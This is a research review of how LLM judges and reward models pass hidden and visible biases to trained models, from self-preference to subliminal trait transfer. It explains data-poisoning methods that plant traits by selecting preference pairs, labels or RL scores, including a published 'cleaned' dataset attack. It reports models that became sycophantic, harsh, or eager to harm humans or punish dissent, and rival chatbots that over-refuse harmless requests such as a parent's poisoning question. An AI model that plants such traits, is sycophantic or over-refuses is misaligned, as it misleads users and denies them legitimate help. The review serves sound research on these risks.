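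The judges also had very different effects on answer length. Before training, 4% of the model's answers hit a limit of about 4,000 characters. After training, 97% did with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the judge, and 16% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Complete answers may need more words, but all five judges used the same rubrics, so the rubrics can't explain the difference between judges.

This is good evidence that a judge's preferences reach the trained model, though the preference here is for long answers, not for the judge's own writing. Liu and colleagues' results also include a small counterexample to favouritism. GPT-4o mini was one of the five training judges and also graded the final test. On a subset of 1,000 questions, it scored the model it had trained at 0.296 and the model trained by DeepSeek-V3.1 at 0.317.

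A developer who watches only the training judge's scores won't notice this kind of drift. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), chatbots trained with small Qwen judges got higher and higher scores from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger outside judge, eventually fell. The fall was steepest with training judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first. gpt-oss-120b is itself an imperfect standard because it favors longer answers.

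### Whether judges favour their own answers

A judge may also favour answers it wrote itself, which is called self-preference. Counting how often a model picks its own answers isn't enough to show this bias, because a strong model's answers often deserve to win. Several recent studies try to separate bias from quality, and their results conflict.

One way to measure a judge's bias toward its own answers is to compare its scores with an independent verdict. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold" judgement of the answers' quality from the score the judge gives them. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, uses human labels instead, and also subtracts any amount by which six unrelated judges overrate the same answers. After both of *PRIMEAPE*'s corrections, most judges still favoured answers from their own model or its family.

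*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) uses more recent models and compares how different judges rank the same answers. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to every question. Self-preference is the average rank an answer gets from the other seven judges minus the rank it gets from the model that wrote it. The first two columns below follow from the published differences and win rates.

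| Model | Average place from the other seven judges | Average place from itself | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

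All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Removing the scoring criteria made little difference. Showing the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions, so hiding names does not prevent the bias. But Ansari and colleagues have not finished their review by physicians, and GPT-5.6 Sol's higher rankings of its own answers may reflect merits that the other judges miss.

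*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) finds that judges also favour other models from their own family. The study used four families of open models and let no judge rate its own answers. Comparing how much each judge supported its own family and the others made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral, mostly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. When the researchers instead compared different judges' support for the same family, Qwen and Yi each gained 7.6 percentage points from a judge of their own family. The gains for all four families were between 3.4 and 8.4 points. Taking human verdicts into account did not shrink the effect, though the two human labellers agreed on only two thirds of the pairs.

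The main case for scepticism about self-preference comes from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* When a model can't solve a maths problem and has to choose between its own wrong answer and a correct one, it may choose more or less at random and vote for itself half the time. Those votes aren't evidence of self-preference if the model votes just as often for another model's wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues made this comparison across 37,448 pairs and found that uncertainty of this kind accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

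Some judges still clearly preferred their own outputs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of winning, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. GPT-4, by contrast, was less favourable to its own weaker news summaries than to those of other models.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, count a judge as biased whether it systematically overrates or underrates its own answers. They tested 20 models on answers of roughly equal quality and found that more capable models were often no fairer. Several that were good at telling strong answers from weak ones still clearly favoured their own. However, they treated two answers as equal if their scores, averaged across two other models, were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Those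 two models differed by 0.54 points on a typical answer, so many of the pairs may not have been equal.

Uncertainty could also explain the two Qwen results in the medical study. An unsure judge tends to place answers nearer the middle of a ranking, so it ranks answers that other judges put near the bottom higher than they do. Uncertainty can't explain the GPT-5.6 Sol result, because the other judges placed that model's answers near the middle and GPT-5.6 Sol placed them close to the top. Together, the studies make it likely that self-preference is real but varies greatly between judges, so a developer would have to measure it for the judge it plans to use.

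### A preference for familiar text

Since judges favour their own answers without seeing names, and do not recognise their students, they are probably responding to the text. Awuni and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that judges prefer answers they find more predictable. On average, judges gave each token about twice the probability when the answer came from their own model family. Controlling for predictability removed 61% of the family effect in their statistical model, though they don't claim that predictability causes the preference.

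*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that changing words in the answers reduced judges' preference for their own wrong answers but couldn't eliminate it. The remaining preference may come partly from shared opinions. A model that recommends a particular treatment when it answers a medical question is likely to rank that treatment highly when it judges, and rewording an answer doesn't change which treatment it recommends.

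When the model being trained writes all the answers, a fixed bonus for certain authors cancels out, as in PRISM's same-model pairs, but a preference for familiar text doesn't. The answer closest to what the judge would have written gets the higher score, and training makes such answers more likely. None of these experiments followed that process from start to finish, but it would explain how Li and colleagues' chatbots could pick up a judge's preferences from its labels alone.

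### What a reward model inherits from its base

An ordinary reward model gives a score instead of a written verdict, but it usually starts as a language model too. Malik and colleagues tested reward models for something like self-preference by having them rank eight chatbots' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen each ranked answers from their own base, or its close relatives, somewhat higher than the other reward models did. This held for both preference datasets. Training on Tülu's preference data, which includes Tülu's own answers, raised Tülu's ranking further.

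Christian and colleagues looked for differences in values. Their main method, exhaustive token search, scores every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a complete answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranks the results. It finds the highest- and lowest-scoring possible answers without sampling, but is practical only for very short answers. The 85,517 tokens that Llama and Gemma share would make more than 7 billion two-token answers.

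The researchers compared ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, on 54 variants of the question. They used a list of words that psychologists sort into agency (individual goals, as in "freedom" or "success") and communion (relationships, as in "love" or "family"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as expected if the rankings reflect values and not just familiar words. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based models, they included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

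The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, conventionally a medium effect. If the rankings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from the group with the higher average would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time. The two groups overlap a good deal, even though their top-ranked words differ.

The finished reward models differ in more than their base. Eight of the ten came from three developers, and three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the underlying language models. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are close in size, showed the same split in the probabilities they assigned to agency and communion words. So did their pretrained versions, before chat training.

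### Treating the gap between two models as a reward

Christian and colleagues also used the algebra behind DPO to describe the whole difference between two language models. DPO recovers a reward from a trained model and its reference copy, and the same formula gives the reward that would turn any model, π₁, into any other, π₂:

r(x, y) = β · log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + c(x)

As in DPO, the last term depends only on the prompt, so it can be ignored. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, a high score means Llama is much more likely than Gemma to give that answer. The same kind of ratio appeared in delta learning, between the two models that wrote the answers.

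The raw ratio gives silly results for tokens that neither model would use. If Gemma gives a token a chance of one in a trillion and Llama one in a billion, the logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, although nobody would ever see the difference. The researchers therefore weighted each score by the token's average probability under the two models:

weighted score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. To test the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten authority-related words, such as "duty" and "obedience". Those words then ranked as the top ten when the copy was compared with the original.

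In the comparison between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first of the 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

The experiments use one-word answers and test only the reward model, so they don't show how much a chatbot's ordinary advice would change. Christian and colleagues point to earlier searches over longer strings that found similar patterns. The preference might matter when a user asks whether to leave a close family for a better job. Raters might think two thoughtful answers equally good, while the reward model scores the one favouring independence or the one favouring staying close higher, depending on its base model.

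### How much preference data it takes to remove the difference

To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. The Gemma version then raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", while the Llama version raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The two stopped converging about a third of the way through training, and a gap remained at the end.

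With a second dataset, the researchers varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, and they estimate that mitigating it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The choice of dataset made little difference. All these runs adjusted only a small set of added weights, so training the whole network might change the estimate.

Even that much data didn't close the gap for every base. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion more strongly than the Gemma one. Its gap with the Llama version didn't shrink during training on the Skywork pairs, and it remained after about 100,000 pairs from the other dataset. Christian and colleagues also found a striking gap between two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, even though another team had trained them on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method deliberately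 preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its leanings too.

The bias probably persists because preference pairs correct a reward model only on the differences they contain. Few pairs depend on whether freedom matters more than love, so the base model still determines most of that ranking. Some reward models that do very well on RewardBench, including those trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, learned from far fewer pairs than these experiments suggest are needed. A high score on such a benchmark shows that a reward model can pick the better answer when one is clearly better, but it is little evidence of which answer the model prefers when neither is.

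## Traits that pass through labels and scores with no visible sign

Since 2025, several research teams have shown that a model can pick up a trait from data in which neither people nor other models can reliably find any sign of it. Finding and deleting suspicious pairs therefore may not protect the reward. Most of the influences described so far do leave visible signs, such as longer answers, a stock phrase or a preference for one word over another.

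Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named the effect in *Subliminal Learning*. In their main experiment, they used a system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation, to tell a model to love owls. This teacher then wrote only lists of numbers, and the researchers discarded any list that broke a strict format. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, the copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. The effect also appeared with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote computer code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers. A misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment through numbers even after the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666. The researchers read many of the examples and asked language models to detect the traits, but neither method worked reliably.

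The effect depends mostly on the teacher and student sharing an origin. Numbers from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student built on GPT-4.1 nano but not one built on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If student and teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever those outputs are about. A model's number lists and the animal it names as its favourite depend on the same weights, so changing the weights to imitate the lists tends to change the animal too, but an unrelated model has different connections between the two.

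Traits can pass between unrelated models more easily through ordinary prose. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Gemma 3 12B wrote normal-looking answers to open-ended prompts, and training on them gave Qwen3 14B and OLMo2 13B a preference for a particular leader, place or religion. The answers still had faint associations with the target, so the researchers don't consider the transfer strictly subliminal. Sometimes the wrong preference emerged, as when data favouring Stalin produced a model that preferred Lenin.

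In all these experiments, the student copied the teacher's text. Preference training can give the student less text to copy, and in reinforcement learning another model may contribute no text at all. But training still depends on which pairs are included, which answer wins and what score an answer gets, and researchers have planted traits through each of these choices.

### Choosing which pairs to keep

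Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, planted traits without writing or relabelling anything. Their method, Logit-Linear Selection, only decides which pairs of an existing preference dataset to keep. It needs a system prompt s that describes the trait, such as a love of elephants, and a teacher model that can calculate how likely each answer is with and without that prompt. Each pair gets a score:

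score = [log P(chosen | s) − log P(rejected | s)] − [log P(chosen) − log P(rejected)]

All four probabilities also depend on the user's question. Suppose the question is about household budgets, and the elephant prompt raises the log-probability of one answer by 0.8 and of the other by 0.3. The pair scores 0.5 if the first answer is the chosen one and −0.5 if it is the rejected one. Neither answer has to mention an elephant. The researchers keep the highest-scoring pairs and train another model on them in the usual way, with no system prompt.

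In the lecture *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (2026), co-author Abhishek Shetty describes the experiments. The team used OLMo2-7B-Instruct to score Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset for training helpful assistants, and kept the top tenth. If the trait was a liking for an animal, they removed every example that mentioned that animal, and if it was a habit of replying in a foreign language, they kept only English examples. They then sampled 100 answers to each of ten general-knowledge prompts and counted how many mentioned the animal or used the language. One trained model, asked about personal finances, compared them to a garden and warned of "the elephant in the bushes". Another was trained on pairs selected with a prompt about a despot who wants to subordinate humanity. When asked how it would handle challenges to its authority as ruler of a kingdom, it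 recommended punishing dissent harshly. The elephant is the more telling example, because the question about ruling a kingdom itself makes a harsh answer more likely.

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified picture of a language model. Every system prompt and every answer corresponds to a long list of numbers, or vector, and multiplying the two vectors gives roughly the log-probability of the answer:

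log P(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

Here φ(s) is the vector for the system prompt and ψ(p, r) is the vector for answer r to question p. The angle brackets mean multiplying the vectors' matching entries and adding the results. Members of the team had previously found that vectors with about 10,000 entries capture most of the structure in a range of modern models.

In this picture, a trait is the direction given by φ(s) minus the vector for an empty system prompt. The score measures how far the difference between the chosen and rejected answers points in that direction. Most pairs have nothing to do with elephants, but their differences still point very slightly towards or away from the elephant direction, and selection keeps the pairs that point towards it.

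These small pushes add up faster than random variation does. Suppose each selected pair pushes the model 0.01 units towards elephants on average, and individual pairs vary by about 1 unit in either direction. After 100 pairs, the trait has contributed 1 unit and chance about 10. After 25,000 pairs, the trait has contributed 250 units and chance about 158. Someone who read a few dozen of the pairs would see nothing unusual.

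Shetty also presents a theorem. If the picture is roughly right and the teacher is close to the model DPO starts from, DPO on the selected pairs shifts that model's preferences in much the same direction as the system prompt would. The theorem doesn't cover a teacher from another family. For that case, Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, also assume that different models represent answers in approximately the same way. A pair that pushes one model towards a trait should then push others too. They regard the effect as bringing out a tendency the model already had, not as teaching it something new.

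There is good evidence that the effect crosses between model families. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that the same selected pairs work on models with different architectures, and Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) repeated the result in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They used a much smaller teacher, OLMo-2-1B, to select 25,000 of 740,000 Tulu 2.5 pairs, about 3%. They selected one set for sycophancy and another for a wish to harm humans, and ran DPO on the teacher and four other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Models trained on the selected pairs showed more of the trait than both the starting models and models trained on randomly chosen pairs.

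When Blank and colleagues used the method to select for sycophancy, it made models trained on Tulu 2.5 meaningfully more sycophantic, but not those trained on Olmo 3's delta pairs. This may be because the delta pairs all contrast the same two Qwen models, which leaves little variety to select from. Aden-Ali and colleagues similarly expect weaker results with ordinary fine-tuning examples, because they consider them less varied than preference pairs.

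A developer is unlikely to do this by accident. Many teams filter preference data with a model, but an ordinary filter scores quality and does not isolate the effect of one instruction. A deliberate attack is easier to imagine, since someone could publish a "cleaned" version of a well-known dataset in which every answer and label is genuine but the examples were selected to pass on a trait.

### Choosing which answer wins

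A judge can also pass on a trait by labelling text that it did not write. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, used two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one as the model to be trained and the other as the judge. The first copy, which had no special instructions, continued each list of numbers in five different ways. The judge then calculated how likely each continuation was under two system prompts, one telling it to love cats and one neutral:

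preference score = log P(continuation | cat prompt) − log P(continuation | neutral prompt)

The highest-scoring continuation became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. After running DPO on up to 30,000 such pairs, the researchers asked the trained model in 50 different ways to pick its favourite from five animals.

To check that the labels were responsible, they trained a second model on the same pairs with chosen and rejected swapped, and a control model on pairs ranked by the neutral judge. If the labels contain a preference for cats, normal training should raise the model's liking for cats above the control's, and swapped training should lower it below the control's. The table gives the changes relative to the control, apparently in percentage points of probability. For comparison, the first column shows models that copied number lists from a biased teacher,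 as in Cloud and colleagues' experiment.

| Target animal | Copying the biased teacher's lists | DPO on the judge's labels | DPO with the labels swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | +6.52 | +5.47 | −7.87 |
| Lion | +1.40 | +9.51 | −3.73 |
| Panda | +4.64 | +0.29 | −1.07 |

All six DPO results go in the expected direction, but the panda results are close to zero. The normally trained model showed a stronger preference for pandas than the swapped one on 52% of the questions, which is about chance, compared with 82% for cats and 96% for lions. Fine-tuning on the chosen lists before DPO increased the panda effect to 4.47 points, while the swapped version stayed level with the control. Magistrali and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on how much the judge favoured each animal to begin with, but leave the question open.

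The labels moved the model nearly as far towards cats as copying did, and much further towards lions, even though a label on a given pair contains only one bit of information. The judge also determined which two of the five lists formed the pair. There are 20 ways to pick a best and a worst from five, so the pair and its label together could contain up to 4.3 bits per prompt, still very little compared with the text of a number list.

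Repeated training doesn't reliably strengthen the trait. Magistrali and colleagues ran a second round, in which the trained models wrote new lists and the judge labelled them again. With plain fine-tuning on the winning lists, the gap between normal and swapped training grew for all three animals, but the largest increase, for lions, was only from 2.3 to 3.7 points. With DPO, the gap shrank for all three, falling from 13.2 to 9.6 points for lions.

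The scoring rule is a more serious limitation, because real judges don't subtract a neutral score. The subtraction removes everything the judge would normally reward and leaves only the effect of the cat prompt. The researchers also tried a more ordinary judge, which read two lists and named the one it preferred. With the trait only in the judge's system prompt, normal training beat swapped training on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, whereas transfer would have put these figures above 50%. A judge also fine-tuned to prefer the animal reached 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats. Even these results came from a judge told to follow its "inner preferences", an instruction that a sensible developer would not include in a grading prompt.

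### Scoring attempts during reinforcement learning

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge's scores alone can pass on a trait. They used GRPO to train two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. For each prompt, the model wrote eight lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.27, under rules that blocked the names of the animals under study. The judge was a copy of the model being trained, given a favourite animal through a system prompt or fine-tuning on 400 examples. Each list's reward was the log-probability the judge assigned to it, with no neutral score subtracted.

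GRPO changes a model's preferences for many reasons that have nothing to do with the judge's favourite animal, so Kim and Choi trained the models in pairs. Both runs in a pair started with the same weights and prompts. One had a judge that favoured, say, sloths, and the other a judge that favoured lemurs. Before and after 80 training steps, the researchers measured the log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur", averaged over 40 test items. They defined transfer as half the difference between the two runs' changes:

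transfer = ½ · (change under the sloth judge − change under the lemur judge)

In one experiment with Llama and number lists, the measure fell by 0.59 under the sloth judge and by 0.77 under the lemur judge, so transfer was 0.09. The model became less likely to name sloths even with the judge that favoured them, though the decline was smaller than with the lemur judge. A positive result therefore means that the two judges had different effects, and a user who saw only one of the finished models might notice no new preference for the animal. The change common to both runs was 1.4 to 8.5 times as large as the transfer, depending on the experiment.

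Kim and Choi combined two models, two kinds of judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals into 48 experiments, most of which they ran with 8 to 28 pairs of runs. They dropped two because the starting model broke the list format too often. They established transfer in the judge's direction in 17 of the 48 at a 5% false discovery rate, meaning about one in twenty of the positive findings should be false. An eighteenth experiment narrowly missed that threshold. Six of these 18 used number lists, which had no letters that could hint at an animal.

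The count is well above what chance would produce. A looser test should give two or three false positives in the judge's direction, but 22 experiments were positive and two pointed the other way. Ten of the 18 remain under a stricter correction that allows for dependence between the experiments. But the shifts are small. The odds of naming one animal over the other differed between the two runs by about 2% in the weakest of the 18 experiments and 18% in the strongest.

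### Where the transfer can fail

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages: emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour.

Emission means that the trait shows up in the judge's scores. A sloth judge and a lemur judge must disagree about the same lists by more than two sloth judges with different wording or training would:

emission = log(spread of score differences between judges with different animals / spread between judges with the same animal)

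This was above zero in 45 of the 46 experiments. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. With number lists, the animal in the prompt shifted the judge's preference for larger or smaller numbers. Much of that shift remained when the researchers changed "You love" to "You hate", so it came mostly from naming the animal. Across six experiments, judges that loved the animal produced transfer in five, judges that hated it in three, and judges that had only "read about" it in two.

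Absorption depends on the model being trained as well as the judge. For each list, Kim and Choi calculate k, which is how much more likely the list becomes when they nudge the model's weights towards naming sloths over lemurs. They also calculate d, half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for that list. Absorption is the correlation between d and k. If it is positive, rewarding the lists that the sloth judge favours also moves the model towards sloths. If it is near zero, the judge's preference falls on lists that have no connection with sloths inside this particular model. For the first training step, the expected transfer is approximately:

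transfer ≈ learning rate × number of lists × absorption × spread of d × spread of k

Transfer accumulates over such steps while the model and its lists keep changing, so measurements at the start predict it only roughly. Across 35 experiments, absorption averaged over several versions of each judge correlated at 0.49 with final transfer. The experiment with the highest absorption showed almost no transfer, and transfer did occur in another experiment whose emission was indistinguishable from noise at the start.

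Few experiments showed a change in the answers the model gives. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 of the experiments and found that the model chose the judge's favourite animal more often in two. Both increases were below one percentage point, and neither is significant after correcting for the 12 tests.

The strongest evidence that the scores carried the trait comes from removing it. Kim and Choi had both judges score every list and split the scores into c, the average of the two, and s, half the difference between a run's own judge and the other one. They then trained on a new reward:

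r = c + α · s

Each run gets its own judge's score when α = 1, as before, and both runs get the same reward when α = 0. In two experiments with sloths and lemurs, switching α from 1 to 0 reduced transfer from 0.073 to −0.034 and from 0.089 to 0.004, although the models still moved about as far from their starting point. The part of the reward removed by this switch made up only a few per cent of the reward's variation. Doubling that part did not significantly increase transfer in either experiment. The −0.034 must be chance, since both runs had the same reward, so estimates from eight pairs of runs are fairly noisy.

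In another test, Kim and Choi replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values that kept only their order. This made no detectable difference, so a judge that only ranks a model's attempts could also pass on a trait.

### Judges that favour rudeness

Kim and Choi also tested traits that a developer would have reason to avoid. They gave one judge a system prompt that said it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and gave the paired judge a prompt about being polite, gentle or neutral. The trained models still wrote only invented words or numbers. Kim and Choi ran 12 experiments, each with 40 pairs of runs.

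Six experiments showed transfer at the end of training, four in the judge's direction and two against it. The largest effect was a shift towards harshness in Qwen. The average shift was almost as large as the standard deviation between pairs of runs, so the effect was consistent but not necessarily big. In three of the experiments, all with Qwen, the choices implied by the model's probabilities when it described its own manner also moved in the judge's direction, by at most one percentage point. These tests measured the model's answers about its style, not whether it had become ruder to users.

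The same experiments tested a check that developers could run before training. Calculating emission and absorption requires only the judge, the starting model and a batch of that model's answers. A developer would name a trait, have the judge score the same answers first with that trait and then with its opposite, and calculate the two figures. Of the 12 experiments, the three with absorption closest to zero showed no transfer at any point. The other nine all began to move in the direction that absorption predicted, but two later reversed.

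If the check raises a concern, replacing the judge may help. Kim and Choi trained Llama with fine-tuned judges that differed only in their random seed, and transfer tended to be greater when the judge's absorption was higher (r = 0.65). But a good result doesn't prove that a judge is safe, because the relationship can change during training and the check covers only traits that someone has thought to name.

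### Why a shared origin matters in some cases

Transfer through scores seems to require a very close relationship between judge and model. Kim and Choi had Qwen judge Llama and Llama judge Qwen, keeping everything else the same. The judges' scores still contained the trait in 45 of 46 experiments, but on different lists from those the model's own judge had favoured, and transfer was not established in any of the 46. Transfer was also absent from 16 experiments with larger judges of 8 billion parameters, half of which came from the trained model's own family, so sharing a family was not enough.

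The tests with the other family's judges used eight pairs of runs per experiment, so they could have missed small effects. But when Kim and Choi pooled the results, transfer was clearly stronger from a model's own judge than from the other family's judges.

Logit-Linear Selection transfers traits between model families more easily, probably because it uses ordinary answers. Models trained on similar text are likely to represent an answer's tone, subject and point of view in similar ways, whereas a number list has almost no meaning, so any connection between it and an animal is an accident of one model's weights. In a pair that scores highly for sycophancy, the chosen answer may be slightly more flattering, but by too little for a reader to notice. Kim and Choi's results with invented words are consistent with this explanation. Both families' judges favoured letters from the animal's name,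 and the small amount of transfer from Llama judges to Qwen correlated closely with absorption (r = 0.84 over ten experiments). Number lists had no such shared clue and showed no such correlation.

Training settings also matter, so a dataset that proves harmless in one training run can still pass on a trait in another. Hu and colleagues studied number lists that had little effect on Llama 3 models under the usual method, which trains a small set of added weights. Using SALVE, their tool for finding hidden traits in data, they recovered the teacher's instruction from the lists, which showed that the signal was present. They then either added 16 random tokens or emojis to the model's system prompt during training and testing, or trained only the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. Each change strengthened the effect and made the animal preference appear in the Llama models.

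### What a rival could pass on

The planted traits in these experiments were much cruder than any a developer is likely to encounter. Magistrali and colleagues told their judge that it thought about cats all the time, and Kim and Choi used similar wording. The trained models whose sizes are given here had at most 14 billion parameters, and those in the reinforcement learning experiments had fewer than 2 billion. Nobody has shown that a commercial chatbot acquired a hidden trait in this way.

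Such traits appear to transfer only weakly from a rival's judge to a model of different origin. If DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, its model would have received written grades from another developer's model. Transfer was weak or in the wrong direction when Magistrali and colleagues' judge stated its choices, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from a judge in a different model family. Visible preferences, such as a judge's preference for long answers, have had far larger effects in experiments.

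Both teams used numbers or invented words, so their findings leave open what happens when a grader reads ordinary answers. A judge from another model family that slightly preferred flattery could choose the more flattering answer in thousands of close comparisons. The resulting labels would resemble the data selected by Logit-Linear Selection, whose effects do transfer between families. A test would need a biased judge from one family to label ordinary answers and a model from another family to train on those labels.

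The conditions for hidden transfer through scores are easiest to meet when the judge and the trained model are versions of the same open model. A small team might well fine-tune a downloaded model and use another copy, with grading instructions, as the judge. Any trait that both copies already share would make little difference, but a trait from the judge's instructions or fine-tuning could pass to the trained model.

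Answers from a rival's model are the greater concern. Olmo 3 picked up sycophancy from harmless-looking answers by Qwen models, which belong to another family. This is the closest thing to a case in which nobody planted the trait. Blank and colleagues also tried six other methods that train on chosen and rejected answers, and each made the model at least as sycophantic as DPO had.

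## Effects on refusals, safeguards and what a chatbot says it is

The change in Olmo 3 was clearly for the worse, since no developer wants a chatbot that gives in to users who are wrong. Changes in refusals are harder to judge. Most developers want a chatbot to refuse to help a burglar but to explain to a curious user how locks work, yet a refusal may read the same in both cases. When the preference data includes answers from a stricter rival, the instructions given to raters largely determine whether they prefer its refusals.

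### Two prompts and three sets of instructions

Suppose a developer compares its chatbot with a strict rival on two prompts. One user asks how to read a former partner's email without getting caught. Another has found a toddler with an open bottle of paracetamol and asks how much is dangerous. The developer's chatbot answers both, and the rival politely declines both.

| Raters' instructions | Email prompt | Paracetamol prompt | Effect on the reward |
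| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the more helpful answer | Answer wins | Answer wins | Refusing lowers the score |
| Choose the less risky answer | Refusal wins | Refusal probably wins | Refusing raises the score |
| Choose a refusal only if an answer would do harm | Refusal wins | Answer wins | The score depends on the request |

Under the first instructions, training pushes the chatbot away from refusing, and it may lose refusals it already had. Under the second, it picks up the rival's caution, including its over-refusal. The developer wanted the chatbot to refuse to help with the email but presumably never meant it to turn the parent away, so the reward for turning the parent away is contamination.

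The third set comes closest to what most developers want, but it can still mislead a reward model if the declined prompts are mostly unsafe or mostly harmless. Suppose nine in ten of the prompts that the rival declined were unsafe, and raters judged every pair correctly. Refusals would then win 90% of their comparisons. A reward model that relied only on the wording of a refusal could predict those votes well by adding ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2 points, to every refusal, including a refusal of the parent's question. If most of the declined prompts were harmless, such a model would subtract points from every refusal, including a refusal of the email prompt. The reward models trained on PRISM favored compliance on new prompts too, and may have learned to do so in this way.

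Many real instructions don't address refusals. The criteria reported for Google's contractors, such as truthfulness, don't determine how to score a refusal. A judge model has also learned its own refusal policy, so it might favour the refusal on the email prompt even when the developer asks for the more helpful answer.

### How preference data changes refusals

Reward models with all of these leanings were already public when *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested dozens of them on pairs of answers in which one was a refusal. The table shows how often three reward models scored the better answer higher.

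| Reward model | Dangerous requests (refusal is better) | Offensive requests (refusal is better) | Harmless requests with alarming words (answer is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starling-RM-34B | 84.0% | 97.0% | 93.6% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0% | 83.0% | 41.6% |
| UltraRM-13B | 18.0% | 21.0% | 94.8% |

Starling and UltraRM both learned from GPT-4's labels, Starling from those in Nectar and UltraRM partly from those in UltraFeedback. GPT-4 graded UltraFeedback on criteria that give little credit for declining a dangerous request, which may explain why UltraRM so rarely preferred a refusal. A 7-billion-parameter Starling model scored 88.6 on safety overall and the larger UltraRM scored 45.8, so size doesn't explain the difference. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the comparison only suggests that a judge's instructions can matter more than which model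 is the judge.

According to Lambert and colleagues, two versions of the chatbot Zephyr differ only in how their developers filtered the UltraFeedback data. Used as reward models, the earlier version scored 70.0 on safety and the later one 54.1, a drop that Lambert and colleagues attribute to the removal of refusals from the data. The later version did better on ordinary chat, scoring 95.3 against 91.6. A team that deletes refusals to make a chatbot less annoying also removes examples of when it should refuse.

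Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, measured how much preference training reduces a chatbot's refusals. They fine-tuned a small model, OLMo-2-1B, on instructions that included safety examples, then ran DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The share of harmful requests the model refused fell by an average of 32.2 percentage points over three test sets. The drop was 11.7 points on AdvBench, whose requests are blunt, and 51.9 on the unsafe part of XSTest, whose requests resemble harmless ones. The average drop was about 9 points when they used pairs from Chatbot Arena instead.

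The choice of preference data therefore made more than a threefold difference, but the two datasets have different judges, prompts and source models, and the experiment didn't separate their effects. Contamination doesn't explain all of the drop in refusals, because the model also refused less after Lu and colleagues trained it with GRPO to find greatest common divisors, a task with no judge and no text from another model. A developer who sees refusals fall after preference training can't assume that a rival model's answers caused the drop.

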